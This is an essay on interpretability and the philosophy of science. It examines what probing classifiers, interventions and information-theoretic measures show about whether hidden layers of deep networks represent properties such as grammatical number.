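# What interpretability findings license us to say about deep networks: hidden-layer representations and the philosophy of science

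## What is a hidden-layer representation, and what is it said to represent?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence, a photograph or the composition of an alloy, into an output by passing numbers through a stack of layers. The layers between the input and the output are its hidden layers. Engineers choose how many layers there are and how training will adjust them, but nobody specifies what a given hidden layer should compute. Researchers can inspect every number in the network, but almost none has a stated meaning.

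Interpretability is the study of what those numbers do. Its findings often take the form "the network represents X", where X might be the syntax of a sentence, the truth of a statement, the position on a game board or the language a user is writing in. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what it takes for one thing to represent another, mostly with maps, equations and simulations in mind. Interpretability researchers and philosophers do not always mean the same thing by "represent", so it is easy to mistake a finding that is well supported in one sense for a finding in the other.

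### A network small enough to work by hand

A network is built from units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, give a network of three units that computes "exclusive or" (XOR): the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. (One unit on its own cannot do this, as Minsky and Papert proved in 1969.) Two of the units form a hidden layer, and the last one produces the output:

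$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - 2h_2)$$

Take the input (1, 1). The first hidden unit gets 1 + 1 = 2. The second gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The output unit then gets 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, which is the right answer. The four possible inputs come out like this:

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Hidden layer $(h_1, h_2)$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|
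| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The middle column holds the activations of the hidden layer. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. Each activation here has two numbers, so it can be plotted as a point on graph paper. A layer of a thousand units gives a point in a thousand-dimensional space, which can't be drawn, but the same geometry applies.

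The hidden layer maps (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point, so no later layer can distinguish them. The first unit runs 0, 1, 1, 2, so it counts the ones, and the second is zero except when both inputs are on. Neither unit alone gives XOR with a single cutoff, but the combination $h_1 - 2h_2$ gives it exactly. A weighted combination of this kind corresponds to a direction in the space, here (1, −2), and its value measures how far along that direction a point lies. Someone who examined the layer one unit at a time would find a counter and a both-on detector, and could miss the quantity that the output depends on.

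Jurafsky and Martin simply stipulate these weights. In a real network, training sets them: a procedure called backpropagation works out, for each weight, which small change would reduce the error on a batch of examples, and repeats this a very large number of times. Deeper networks also repeat the arithmetic itself. If $a^{[k]}$ is the activation of layer $k$, then

$$a^{[k]} = g\left(W^{[k]}a^{[k-1]} + b^{[k]}\right)$$

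where the table $W^{[k]}$ holds the layer's weights, $b^{[k]}$ its biases, and $g$ is the nonlinear function. Transformers, the type of network behind current language systems, depart from this in a way that will matter. A transformer keeps a separate activation for every word (strictly, every token, which may be a piece of a word), and each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing what came before. So "the activation at layer 6" is an incomplete phrase until somebody adds at which word.

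Directions matter in large networks too, and for more reasons than in the small one. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how individual units often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. One proposed cause is superposition: the network may encode more properties than the layer has units by giving each property its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Also, no operation in a transformer's running total singles out the individual units, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the computation. We therefore have no more reason to expect a meaning in unit 412 than in any other direction. Barez and colleagues treat both superposition and the idea that concepts are directions as hypotheses, and they list counterexamples in which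 the relevant structure is not a single direction.

Researchers examine activations in three main ways. First, they train a small model, called a probe, to predict a property from the activation alone. Second, they intervene by changing an activation during a run and observing the output. In the XOR network, setting $h_2$ to zero on the input (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to 2, a value the network never produces on an ordinary input. Third, they break activations into parts, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary.

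### Two senses of "represent"

In machine learning, "representation" can mean very little. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) gives the usual definition, a transformed version of the input that captures what later tasks need, and applies it to single neurons, whole layers and the entire activation space. On this usage, almost any layer in a working network qualifies. The point (1, 0), for example, is a representation of the input (0, 1) more or less because the network computed it from that input.

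Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note this loose usage and suspect that people use the word because they assume something stronger, namely an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and in that way to drive appropriate behaviour. They also distinguish the vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from the content, what that state represents. People use the word "feature" for both. Sometimes it means a direction in a layer, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. As a result, "the network has a Golden Gate Bridge feature" can be meant as a claim that some direction deserves a name but taken as a claim that we know what the direction stands for. It is safer to use "feature" only for the direction (or subspace) and to treat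 its meaning as a further question.

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, the philosopher Eamon Duede (2023) distinguishes a functional conception of representation from a relational one. On the functional conception, which machine learning shares with neuroscience, a representation is an internal mechanism that has identifiable effects on behaviour or helps the system reach a goal. On the relational conception, which philosophers of science apply to scientific models, a representation stands for a target by resembling it, corresponding to it, denoting it or exemplifying some of its properties. Duede thinks deep networks trivially represent in the functional sense, but he considers it an open question whether they represent in the relational sense and, if so, in how much detail.

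One difference between the two senses is who uses the representation. A pattern of activity in a rat's brain that steers the rat towards food is useful to the rat, even if no scientist learns anything about the maze from it. A cardboard model of a palace plays no role in the palace itself, but helps visitors learn the layout. The categories can overlap, and Duede thinks the brain probably represents in both senses. But evidence that a pattern is useful to the system containing it is not yet evidence that people can use it to learn about what it represents.

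Some parts of a network do represent relationally. Suppose a network takes in a basketball player's height and weight and puts out points per game. The first input slot represents height because the training data has a column of heights, which somebody measured. The output slot gets its meaning in the same way. From this, Duede concludes that the network as a whole has a target. The hidden layers, however, have no corresponding columns in the data. A street map represents a city, but it doesn't follow that each fibre of the paper represents a part of the city. Likewise, the network's having a target doesn't settle whether the 40th direction in its third layer has one. Duede therefore avoids the word "representation" for what hidden layers do and calls their operations "learned transformations", a clumsier term that doesn't assume they represent anything.

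### From description to network to world

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016, revised May 2026) defines a target system as the part or aspect of the world that a representation is about. It also requires any theory of scientific representation to allow that people can arrive at claims about the target by reasoning about the representation. For example, a doctor looks at an X-ray and concludes something about a bone. Philosophers call this surrogative reasoning, and they call a single step of it a surrogative inference.

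Declaring that one thing stands for another is not enough to let anyone learn about the second by studying the first. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen, whose example the encyclopedia borrows, hold that a diner can make a salt shaker represent Madagascar just by saying so. Even if they are right, studying the salt shaker will teach nobody anything about Madagascar. Contessa (2007), in *Scientific Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, argues that the user must also interpret the representation in terms of the target, in a way that permits inferences from one to the other. He adds that these inferences must be valid but need not be sound. A traveller who infers from an old map that there is a bridge has read the map correctly, even if the bridge has since fallen down. A theory of representation has to allow for misrepresentation, because many scientific models are wrong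 but still represent their targets.

Interpretability involves two such inferences in sequence. The first is from a description to the network it describes. The description may be a label on a direction, a diagram of a few connected components, or a simpler program that behaves similarly. The second is from the network to the world, as when a chemist uses a trained network as a scientific model of materials. The network is the target of the first inference and the model in the second, but these roles are easy to confuse because machine learning researchers call the network "the model" in both cases.

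Duede calls the two aims model-directed and world-directed interpretation, where "model" means the network. The aim of model-directed interpretation is to understand how the network arrives at its outputs and how it would behave under changes. The aim of world-directed interpretation is to learn about the target from what goes on inside the network. His example of moving from the first to the second is ElemNet, a network that predicts a material's formation enthalpy (roughly, the heat taken in or given off as a compound forms) from its elemental composition. Its developers inspected its activations and reported that the first layer clusters elements by their group and period in the periodic table, while later layers reflect more of the interactions between elements. These claims are model-directed, but the developers also said that the network had learned essential domain knowledge. Duede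 objects that nobody had shown that the layers have such contents. He thinks the developers read the chemistry into the pattern, encouraged by the general idea that deep networks build complex concepts out of simple ones.

The objection seems right about what the activations alone can show, but it does not rule out every such step. Duede himself accepts that if a network's accuracy depends heavily on a certain input, this can give scientists some initial evidence that the corresponding quantity matters for what they are predicting. That step is legitimate because the input already denotes a quantity, whereas scientists would first have to show that a hidden direction denotes one.

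*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes a more hopeful view of the network-to-world inference. It argues that trained networks can in principle track real patterns in a target's data, and that a successful mapping need not reproduce the target's dynamics in their own mathematical form. The argument rests partly on a theorem that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a compact (closed and bounded) region to any desired accuracy. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training found them. Allowing the mapping to take a different mathematical form lets more networks count as tracking the world, but it also makes it harder to say which part of the world a given hidden direction corresponds to.

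The two inferences can fail separately. If a network has picked up a quirk of its data, even a perfectly accurate description of the network leads to a false conclusion about materials. A faulty description can also lead to a false conclusion, even when the network represents the world very accurately. Many researchers need only the first inference, such as those who want to know whether a chatbot is deceiving its user, because they are studying the network itself.

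### One sentence, many claims

A typical interpretability finding is that "the network represents grammatical number in layer 6." The usual test case is agreement between subject and verb. In "The author of the letters writes", the verb must agree with "author", not the nearer noun "letters". *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) explains the standard task, in which the network succeeds if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. A researcher who reports the finding could mean any of the following, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

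1. Number is available. Given only the layer-6 activation, a probe can tell whether the subject is singular or plural. This could be true even if no later layer made any use of the fact.

2. Number has a simple format, such as a single direction. This goes beyond availability. In the XOR network, $h_1$ on its own settles the answer (1 means yes, 0 and 2 mean no), but no cutoff on $h_1$ can read it off.

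3. Number is in layer 6, as opposed to somewhere else. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) examined BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, and found the encoding at the subject's position in the first layer and at the verb's position in the last. In the middle layers it was spread over several positions, particularly in sentences with more than one cue to number. There, "in layer 6" may not pick out any one activation.

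4. The network uses the encoding. In the same BERT experiments, the verb forms were 91% correct before an intervention on the encoding of number and up to 85% incorrect after it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts a gentler case with an LSTM, an older kind of language network: the experimenters nudged the activation so that a probe's answer moved slightly towards the truth, and the network's agreement improved.

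5. The content is number, and not something that usually accompanies it, like the ending "-s" on a noun or the form of the verb that is about to come.

6. The encoding explains the behaviour: the network gets agreement right because of it, across the range of sentences that the researcher has in mind, and not only in the ones tested.

7. English works this way, or English speakers do. Now the target is a language or a mind, and BERT has become a scientific model of it. With grammatical number this last claim looks harmless, but only because linguists had established the category long before anyone trained a probe to find it. A chemist who finds an unfamiliar direction in a network like ElemNet has no such independent knowledge to fall back on.

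## What does a successful probe show?

A successful probe shows that a property such as grammatical number is available in a layer, at least to that probe. Whether the result supports a stronger claim depends on what else could have produced the probe's score.

### Training and scoring a probe

To probe for part of speech, for example, a researcher needs sentences in which linguists have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on. She runs the sentences through the network and saves the activation at each word from one chosen layer. The network's weights stay frozen, so it can't adapt to the new task. She then trains a separate predictor on pairs of activations and labels, and checks its accuracy on sentences she held out of the training.

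The simplest predictor is a linear probe. For each possible label, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, adds a bias, and picks the label with the highest total. A nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), has one or more hidden layers of its own between the activation and the label. In the XOR network, a linear probe on the raw inputs can get at most three of the four cases right, but one on the hidden layer can get all four, because $h_1 - 2h_2$ equals the correct answer. A nonlinear probe can get all four right from either the raw inputs or the hidden layer.

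Researchers disagree about whether probes should be linear or nonlinear, and Davies and Khakzar (2024) collect the arguments in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. A network that sorts inputs into classes must make the classes linearly separable by its last layer, so a linear probe is a natural choice there. A simple probe is also less able to learn the task by itself. But earlier layers need not store information linearly, and the network's later layers are nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that a linear probe misses. There must still be some limit on how complex a probe can be. Davies and Khakzar point to captioning systems in which engineers train a whole language network on top of a frozen image network. One could call the language network a probe, but nobody would attribute its command of English to the image network.

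In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) notes that a probe's score depends on the network, the data that trained it, the probe, and the data that trained the probe. A score of 87.8%, for example, means little without a baseline, such as the score from always guessing the most common label, from word vectors that ignore context, or from a network with random weights, which can be surprisingly high. Belinkov also found that researchers had drawn different conclusions from high scores. Some inferred that the activations were of good quality, some that the information was easy to extract, and some that the network relied on it.

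### Did the probe learn the task itself?

An MLP probe with a thousand hidden units, trained on forty thousand labelled sentences, might learn that "dog" is a noun and "eat" a verb, and use the activation only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

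They probed the first layer of ELMo, a language network from 2018, with 45 part-of-speech tags:

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. The large MLP's accuracy on the random tags shows how much it could have achieved by memorising. On a second task, finding which word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically, an MLP did slightly better with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%).

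Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to access in the first layer, which would help a probe that works partly by memorising.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that there is nothing wrong with memorising. Much of knowing a language is knowing words, so favouring probes that memorise poorly is an odd way to measure linguistic knowledge. The control task also differs from language, where a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. No word in the control task is ambiguous, so the best possible predictor for it is a lookup table.

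Another difficulty is the premise that only the probe can learn random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) rightly questions this premise, after finding that a probing method that had looked highly selective on other tests reached 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. A random tag depends only on the identity of the word, which the activation usually carries. The score on random tags therefore partly measures how easy it is to recover the word from the layer. Hewitt and Liang's own explanation of the difference between ELMo's layers assumes this.

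The idea has still proved useful, provided that the control tests for the shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a language network's written-out reasoning to predict whether patching a given activation (copying it into another run) will succeed. Patching works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. Shuffling random tags among words would not have tested for this shortcut. All 50 main probes beat the same-position control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1.

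### The information was already in the input

Pimentel and colleagues have a more basic objection, which starts from what probing is supposed to measure. If the question is how much information a layer has about a property, the natural quantity is the mutual information between the property $T$ and the activation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the activation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe's average error in bits is never below it. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the label, and a probe with lower error gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex, and it makes no sense to ask whether the layer encodes the property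 or the probe has "just learned the task".

But the same mathematics makes the answer uninteresting, because we know it before training any probe. According to the data-processing inequality, no computation on a signal can add information about what the signal is about. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence does. If the network also gives different activations to different sentences, as Pimentel and colleagues think is almost certain, then one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so they contain exactly as much information. For XOR with four equally likely inputs, the raw inputs and the hidden layer each carry the full one bit of information about the output, and the hidden layer only makes that bit easier to read.

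*Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) explains that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". An unlimited decoder could tell from the retina's activity what object a person is looking at, but it does not follow that the retina recognises objects.

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how far practice is from the ideal. They probed a multilingual version of BERT for part of speech in eleven languages and compared it with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was initially 3.61 bits. The fastText probe left 0.39 bits and the BERT probe left 0.23, so context contributed very little. BERT did better than fastText in only five languages. In Turkish it did worse, leaving 0.36 bits against 0.23, which should be impossible if one can recover the word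 itself from BERT's activation. This happened because the probes had limited training data and could not extract all the information that was there. The experiment had therefore measured how hard the information was to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field should define ease of extraction properly.

(They also suggest a different control, which removes the context from the activation and leaves the labels alone. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controls on labels and controls on activations are equivalent so long as they are randomised, so less hangs on this choice than one might think.)

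### Measuring how hard the probe had to work

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers a definition. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A trained probe helps because a label to which it gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. A label with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and a label with probability 0.99 takes about a seventieth of a bit. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the bits needed to send it must be counted too.

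One way to count it is to charge Alice for sending the probe's weights. The other, called the online code, avoids sending them. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any help. She and Bob each train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far, she compresses the next, larger batch, and so on until Bob has the lot. With $K$ possible labels, a first batch of $t_1$ labels, and $\theta_i$ for the probe's weights after the $i$-th round of training, the total cost is

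$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where the $x$'s are activations, the $y$'s are labels and $S$ is the number of batches. If there is a simple relation between activations and labels, the probe finds it early and the later batches cost very little. If the probe has to memorise, it keeps paying.

Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's comparison on ELMo with a large MLP as the probe. On the first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones. The description lengths, which include the probe's weights, were 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. The method also prunes units that the probe can do without, leaving 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random ones. At the embedding layer underneath, where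 each word has a fixed vector, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter description, at 163 kilobits against 267. Across ten versions of the probe at that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but their description was never shorter.

This is an improvement on accuracy, and it largely removes the need to pick a probe size by hand. But the number of bits still depends on the family of probes and on how Alice and Bob train them, so ease of extraction is not a property of the layer alone. A property that is easy for a researcher's MLP to extract may not be easy for the network's next layer to extract. There is some evidence that ease of extraction by a probe is related to use by the network. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues, who found that networks' predictions tended to be consistent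 with properties that had short descriptions.

### Is the probe reading the right property?

Suppose a robot's training videos always show it picking up a red mug, and a probe appears to predict "the height of the object named in the instruction". It may instead be predicting the height of the red mug. If so, testing the probe on held-out videos from the same collection won't reveal the error, because the red mug is the target there too. A control task won't reveal it either, because the information about the mug's height is real and easy to extract.

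The mug example comes from *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to distinguish two grades of success. A property is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it well on new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still predicts it well when the researcher changes the inputs to change the property. For example, if the researcher switches the instruction from the mug to a blue bowl, the probe should then predict the bowl's height.

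Bhardwaj and colleagues tested $\pi_{0.5}$, a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. A linear probe on an early layer predicted the fraction of the task still to be done almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is perfect). The layer had also passed a control in which even large MLP probes did much better on the real labels than on shuffled ones. The researchers then changed a noun in the instruction, so that a robot already handling a pear was told to move an apple. The fraction remaining should have risen to nearly 1, but the probe's output hardly changed. The probe apparently relied on the images alone.

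With the robot probe, a control with random or shuffled labels can rule out that the probe succeeded by memorising, but we can't use it to distinguish task progress from something that looks like task progress in the training data. Barez and colleagues therefore overstate what high selectivity shows when they write that it indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then trained a second probe on a later layer and added instructions with swapped nouns to its training data, labelled "no progress". This probe did respond to the swap, though its $R^2$ on ordinary inputs fell to 0.33, which they attribute to the rough labels and to progress being harder to read from the later layer. They count the result as strong decodability. But because the probe was trained on noun swaps, its success on them is weaker evidence than their definition seems to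 require. A better test would use a type of change that was not in its training data, such as a rearranged table.

### Where is the information?

Even when a probe reads the right property, its weights are a poor guide to where in the layer the information lies. Consider a layer with two units. Let $s$ be the property of interest, equal to $+1$ for plural and $-1$ for singular, and let $n$ be some unrelated quantity that varies a good deal more (normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 3). The units compute

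$$h_1 = s + n, \qquad h_2 = n$$

so that $s = h_1 - h_2$. A linear probe will find this and score 100%, with a weight of $+1$ on the first unit and $-1$ on the second. It is tempting to conclude that the two units are equally involved in representing number. But $h_2$ has nothing to do with number, and someone who could see only $h_2$ would do no better than tossing a coin. The probe needs it in order to cancel the noise in $h_1$, which gives only about 63% accuracy on its own.

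The weights also give the wrong direction for changing the property. Moving the activation along the probe's direction, (1, −1), far enough to raise $s$ by 1 also lowers $n$ by a half. To change $s$ alone, one has to move along (1, 0). This is the direction in which the activation varies with the property, and one finds it by predicting $h_1$ and $h_2$ from $s$, the reverse of what the probe does.

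### Predicting activations from properties

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) proposes a systematic way to compare how well different properties predict a network's activations. Its encoding probe uses linear regression to predict the activations from a set of labelled properties. The researchers then remove one group of properties, refit the regression, and measure how much more of the variation in the activations is left unexplained. Neuroscientists have long analysed brain recordings this way, and Ivanova and colleagues had already recommended the method for comparing properties in networks. An ordinary probe can't make such comparisons, because identifying one of hundreds of speakers and identifying one of a few dozen speech sounds are different tasks that aren't equally difficult.

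The main test case was wav2vec2, a network trained on recordings of speech. With ordinary probes, Shen and colleagues identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. When they instead predicted the activations from properties of the recordings, speech sounds and acoustic measurements such as pitch contributed more than the speaker's identity at every layer, even though the probes had identified the speaker more accurately. In a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, the top layers contained almost nothing except the speaker's identity, yet an ordinary probe could still read speech sounds from them with accuracy well above the baseline.

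Shen and colleagues also tested the common suspicion that a probe that seems to detect syntax is only recognising words and inferring their usual grammatical roles. They included word vectors and syntactic properties together, for both BERT and the speech networks. Word vectors contributed more, but removing the syntactic properties while keeping the word vectors made the predictions worse, so word identity (as fastText vectors capture it) can't fully explain the results.

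In the two-unit layer, a probe decodes number perfectly, even though number contributes little to the layer's variation. The variance of $h_1$ is 10 and that of $h_2$ is 9, and $s$ accounts for 1 of the total of 19, so number explains about 5% of the variation. We can't infer from either the probe's accuracy or this percentage whether the rest of the network depends on number, because the output might depend on a small part of the variation and not on a large part. Shen and colleagues accept that their method is observational and can't determine this.

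Shen and colleagues' ranking of properties also needs caution, because a property described in more detail can explain more. The word vectors had 100 dimensions and the acoustic measurements had 25. When they cut the word vectors to 25 dimensions for wav2vec2, the vectors kept about 57% of their contribution on average. They therefore trust comparisons of one property across several networks more than comparisons of different properties within one network.

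### When a probe fails

Low accuracy usually doesn't show that the property is missing from the layer, or even that it is not there in a usable form, although early papers often read it that way. The linear probe on the raw XOR inputs fails because it is too simple, even though the inputs determine the answer completely. The Turkish probe on BERT had too little data, so it did worse than a simpler baseline although the information must have been there.

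Data matters especially when someone claims that one layer or network beats another by a small margin. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found that common probing datasets range from a few hundred examples to over 100,000. They recommend running a small pilot study and using the gap it shows to estimate how many examples one needs to confirm it. (Their formula seems to undercount the possible probes: $D + 1$ weights with $2^{32}$ values each allow $(2^{32})^{D+1}$ combinations, not $2^{32} \times (D+1)$. Their figures, such as 40,000 examples to get within five points of the best achievable accuracy on a 4,096-dimensional activation, are therefore a rule of thumb and not a guarantee, though the recommended sizes did work in their tests.)

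A probe's failure to find a property is more informative if several kinds of probe fail with plenty of data, and if the same probes succeed on another layer. The failure is conclusive only if inputs that differ in the property produce the same activation. In the XOR network's hidden layer, (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activation, so no probe of any size could tell them apart.

### The same inference in neuroscience

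Neuroscientists were training classifiers on brain recordings before anyone probed a language network, and they have had much the same debate about what successful decoding shows. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the crucial inference the decoder's dictum: if one can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. They argue that the dictum is false and that decodability is a poor guide to content, although they think better-supported inferences from decoding are possible. The dictum survives in *Canonical template tracking*, a methods paper from 2023, which states that decoding above chance provides information about the content of brain representations.

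One popular fix is to allow only linear decoders, because a downstream neuron could compute the same weighted sum. Ivanova and colleagues find this reasonable as an approximation but note that neurons, like most steps between layers in a language network, also compute nonlinear functions. Even a successful linear probe shows only that a later stage could read the information. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes could decode a property that the experimenters had inserted at random into half of the inputs, which suggests that a network can carry information irrelevant to its task. Testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention.

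Defenders of probing mostly concede this and make a more modest claim. Ivanova and colleagues argue that the right probe depends on the purpose, and several purposes don't require the dictum. Experimenters can use a probe to find which part of an activation to alter, or to discover structure that nobody built in. Alain and Bengio found that object classes became easier to separate linearly in the deeper layers of image networks. The interesting result was the simplicity of the relation, which an unrestricted probe would have missed.

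For some purposes, it matters only that the information is available in the activations. Shen and colleagues give the example of privacy, where if a probe can identify the speaker from stored activations, so can an intruder, whether or not the network uses that information. Bhardwaj and colleagues used their first robot probe as an alarm that goes off when predicted progress falls behind schedule, and it performed comparably to detectors trained on labelled failures. This probe did not respond to the instruction, so it would be a bad alarm for a robot that makes steady progress on the wrong task, though it could still be a good one for a robot that stalls.

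## When does information in a layer count as a representation?

The rings of a tree carry information about rainfall. A wet year usually leaves a wide ring, so a climate scientist can measure the rings to estimate how much it rained in each year of the tree's life. The wood carries water and holds the tree upright, but nothing the tree does depends on what its rings indicate about rainfall.

A successful probe shows that a researcher can read something off a layer, but leaves open whether the network does so too. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, calls this kind of connection natural information, which exists wherever one thing varies reliably with another. For a state to be a representation in the sense that interests Wu, the system must also use it in a way that is sensitive to what the state is about, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong.

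Without some such restriction, almost everything would represent almost everything. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the type of ink at the factory that printed it. The problem is worse for a layer of BERT. If one could in principle recover the whole input sentence from the layer's activations, they carry information about anything that follows from the sentence, including the number of letters in it.

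### Three criteria and a test for each

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept in some form, and turns each into an experiment on a network. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

1. the pattern bears information about the property;
2. the network uses that information to perform its task;
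3. an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for a particular input.

She uses "pattern" to mean all the activations that a layer produces across the inputs of a task. A single activation carries no information by itself, just as a raised flag means nothing until we know what its other positions would mean.

Suppose BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us." It should give "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A layer contains information about grammatical number if a probe can classify the subject as singular or plural from the layer's activations.

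To test whether the network uses this information, we change the activation so that it no longer indicates whether the subject is singular or plural, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output gets worse in the way we'd expect. If the network gave 99% to "is" and 1% to "are" before the change, it should now give each about 50%. A shift to 99% for "was" might also be worse, but it wouldn't be evidence that the network had been using grammatical number, because "was" is also singular.

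Harding adds two safeguards. First, the change must make every plausible probe for number less certain, not only the one the researcher trained, because nobody knows how the later layers read the information. Second, probes for other properties must give the same answers as before. Otherwise the change might damage the layer's information about which noun is the subject, and the two verb forms could then become about equally likely even if the information about number was intact.

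To test for misrepresentation, we need a sentence that BERT gets wrong. Suppose it prefers "wave" when "waves" is correct, and we suspect that the activation misrepresents the subject as plural because "children" is the nearer noun. We change the activation until the plausible probes predict "singular", again leaving other properties alone. If BERT now prefers "waves", that supports the suspicion. The LSTM experiment, in which a small change to the activations towards the correct grammatical number improved agreement, is a rough version of this test.

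The third criterion, that a state can be wrong about a property, matters because people often want to explain a network's failures. It is easy to overlook because information and use already seem to explain the network's successes. If a state merely varies with a property, a mismatch only weakens the correlation and doesn't make the state wrong.

Harding's test has a small problem, because it counts an activation as misrepresenting number whenever moving it closer to the truth improves the output in the expected way. Suppose the probes already gave "singular" a probability of 80%, and raising this to 95% makes "waves" somewhat more likely. The original activation would then count as misrepresenting the subject, though it seems more natural to call it right but uncertain. Harding's advice to look mainly at inputs that the network gets wrong avoids the clearest of these cases.

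She offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. The tests are ideals that real experiments approximate, so the evidence for a representation comes in degrees.

### What fixes the content?

A state that meets the criteria represents something, and a theory of content is supposed to explain why it represents that thing and not another that usually goes with it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a state that might represent cats, dogs or cat-shaped things.

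On a simple causal theory, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. This theory has trouble accounting for error. If foxes at dusk also reliably cause the "cat" state, then the state represents "cat, or fox at dusk", and responding to a fox is not a mistake. Fred Dretske tried to repair the theory by adding a learning period, in which a state that indicates something acquires the function of indicating it. If the state later occurs without that thing, it counts as an error. Wu objects that a system could acquire such a function only if it were already organised to respond to the indicator, and that organisation is part of what the theory was meant to explain.

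Dretske's repair already relies on the idea behind teleosemantic theories, that a state's content depends on what the state is for. Just as a heart is for pumping blood even when it fails to pump, a state can be for indicating cats even when a fox sets it off. Selection or learning gives the state its purpose. Teleosemanticists disagree about whether to look at the mechanism that produces the state or the mechanisms that use it.

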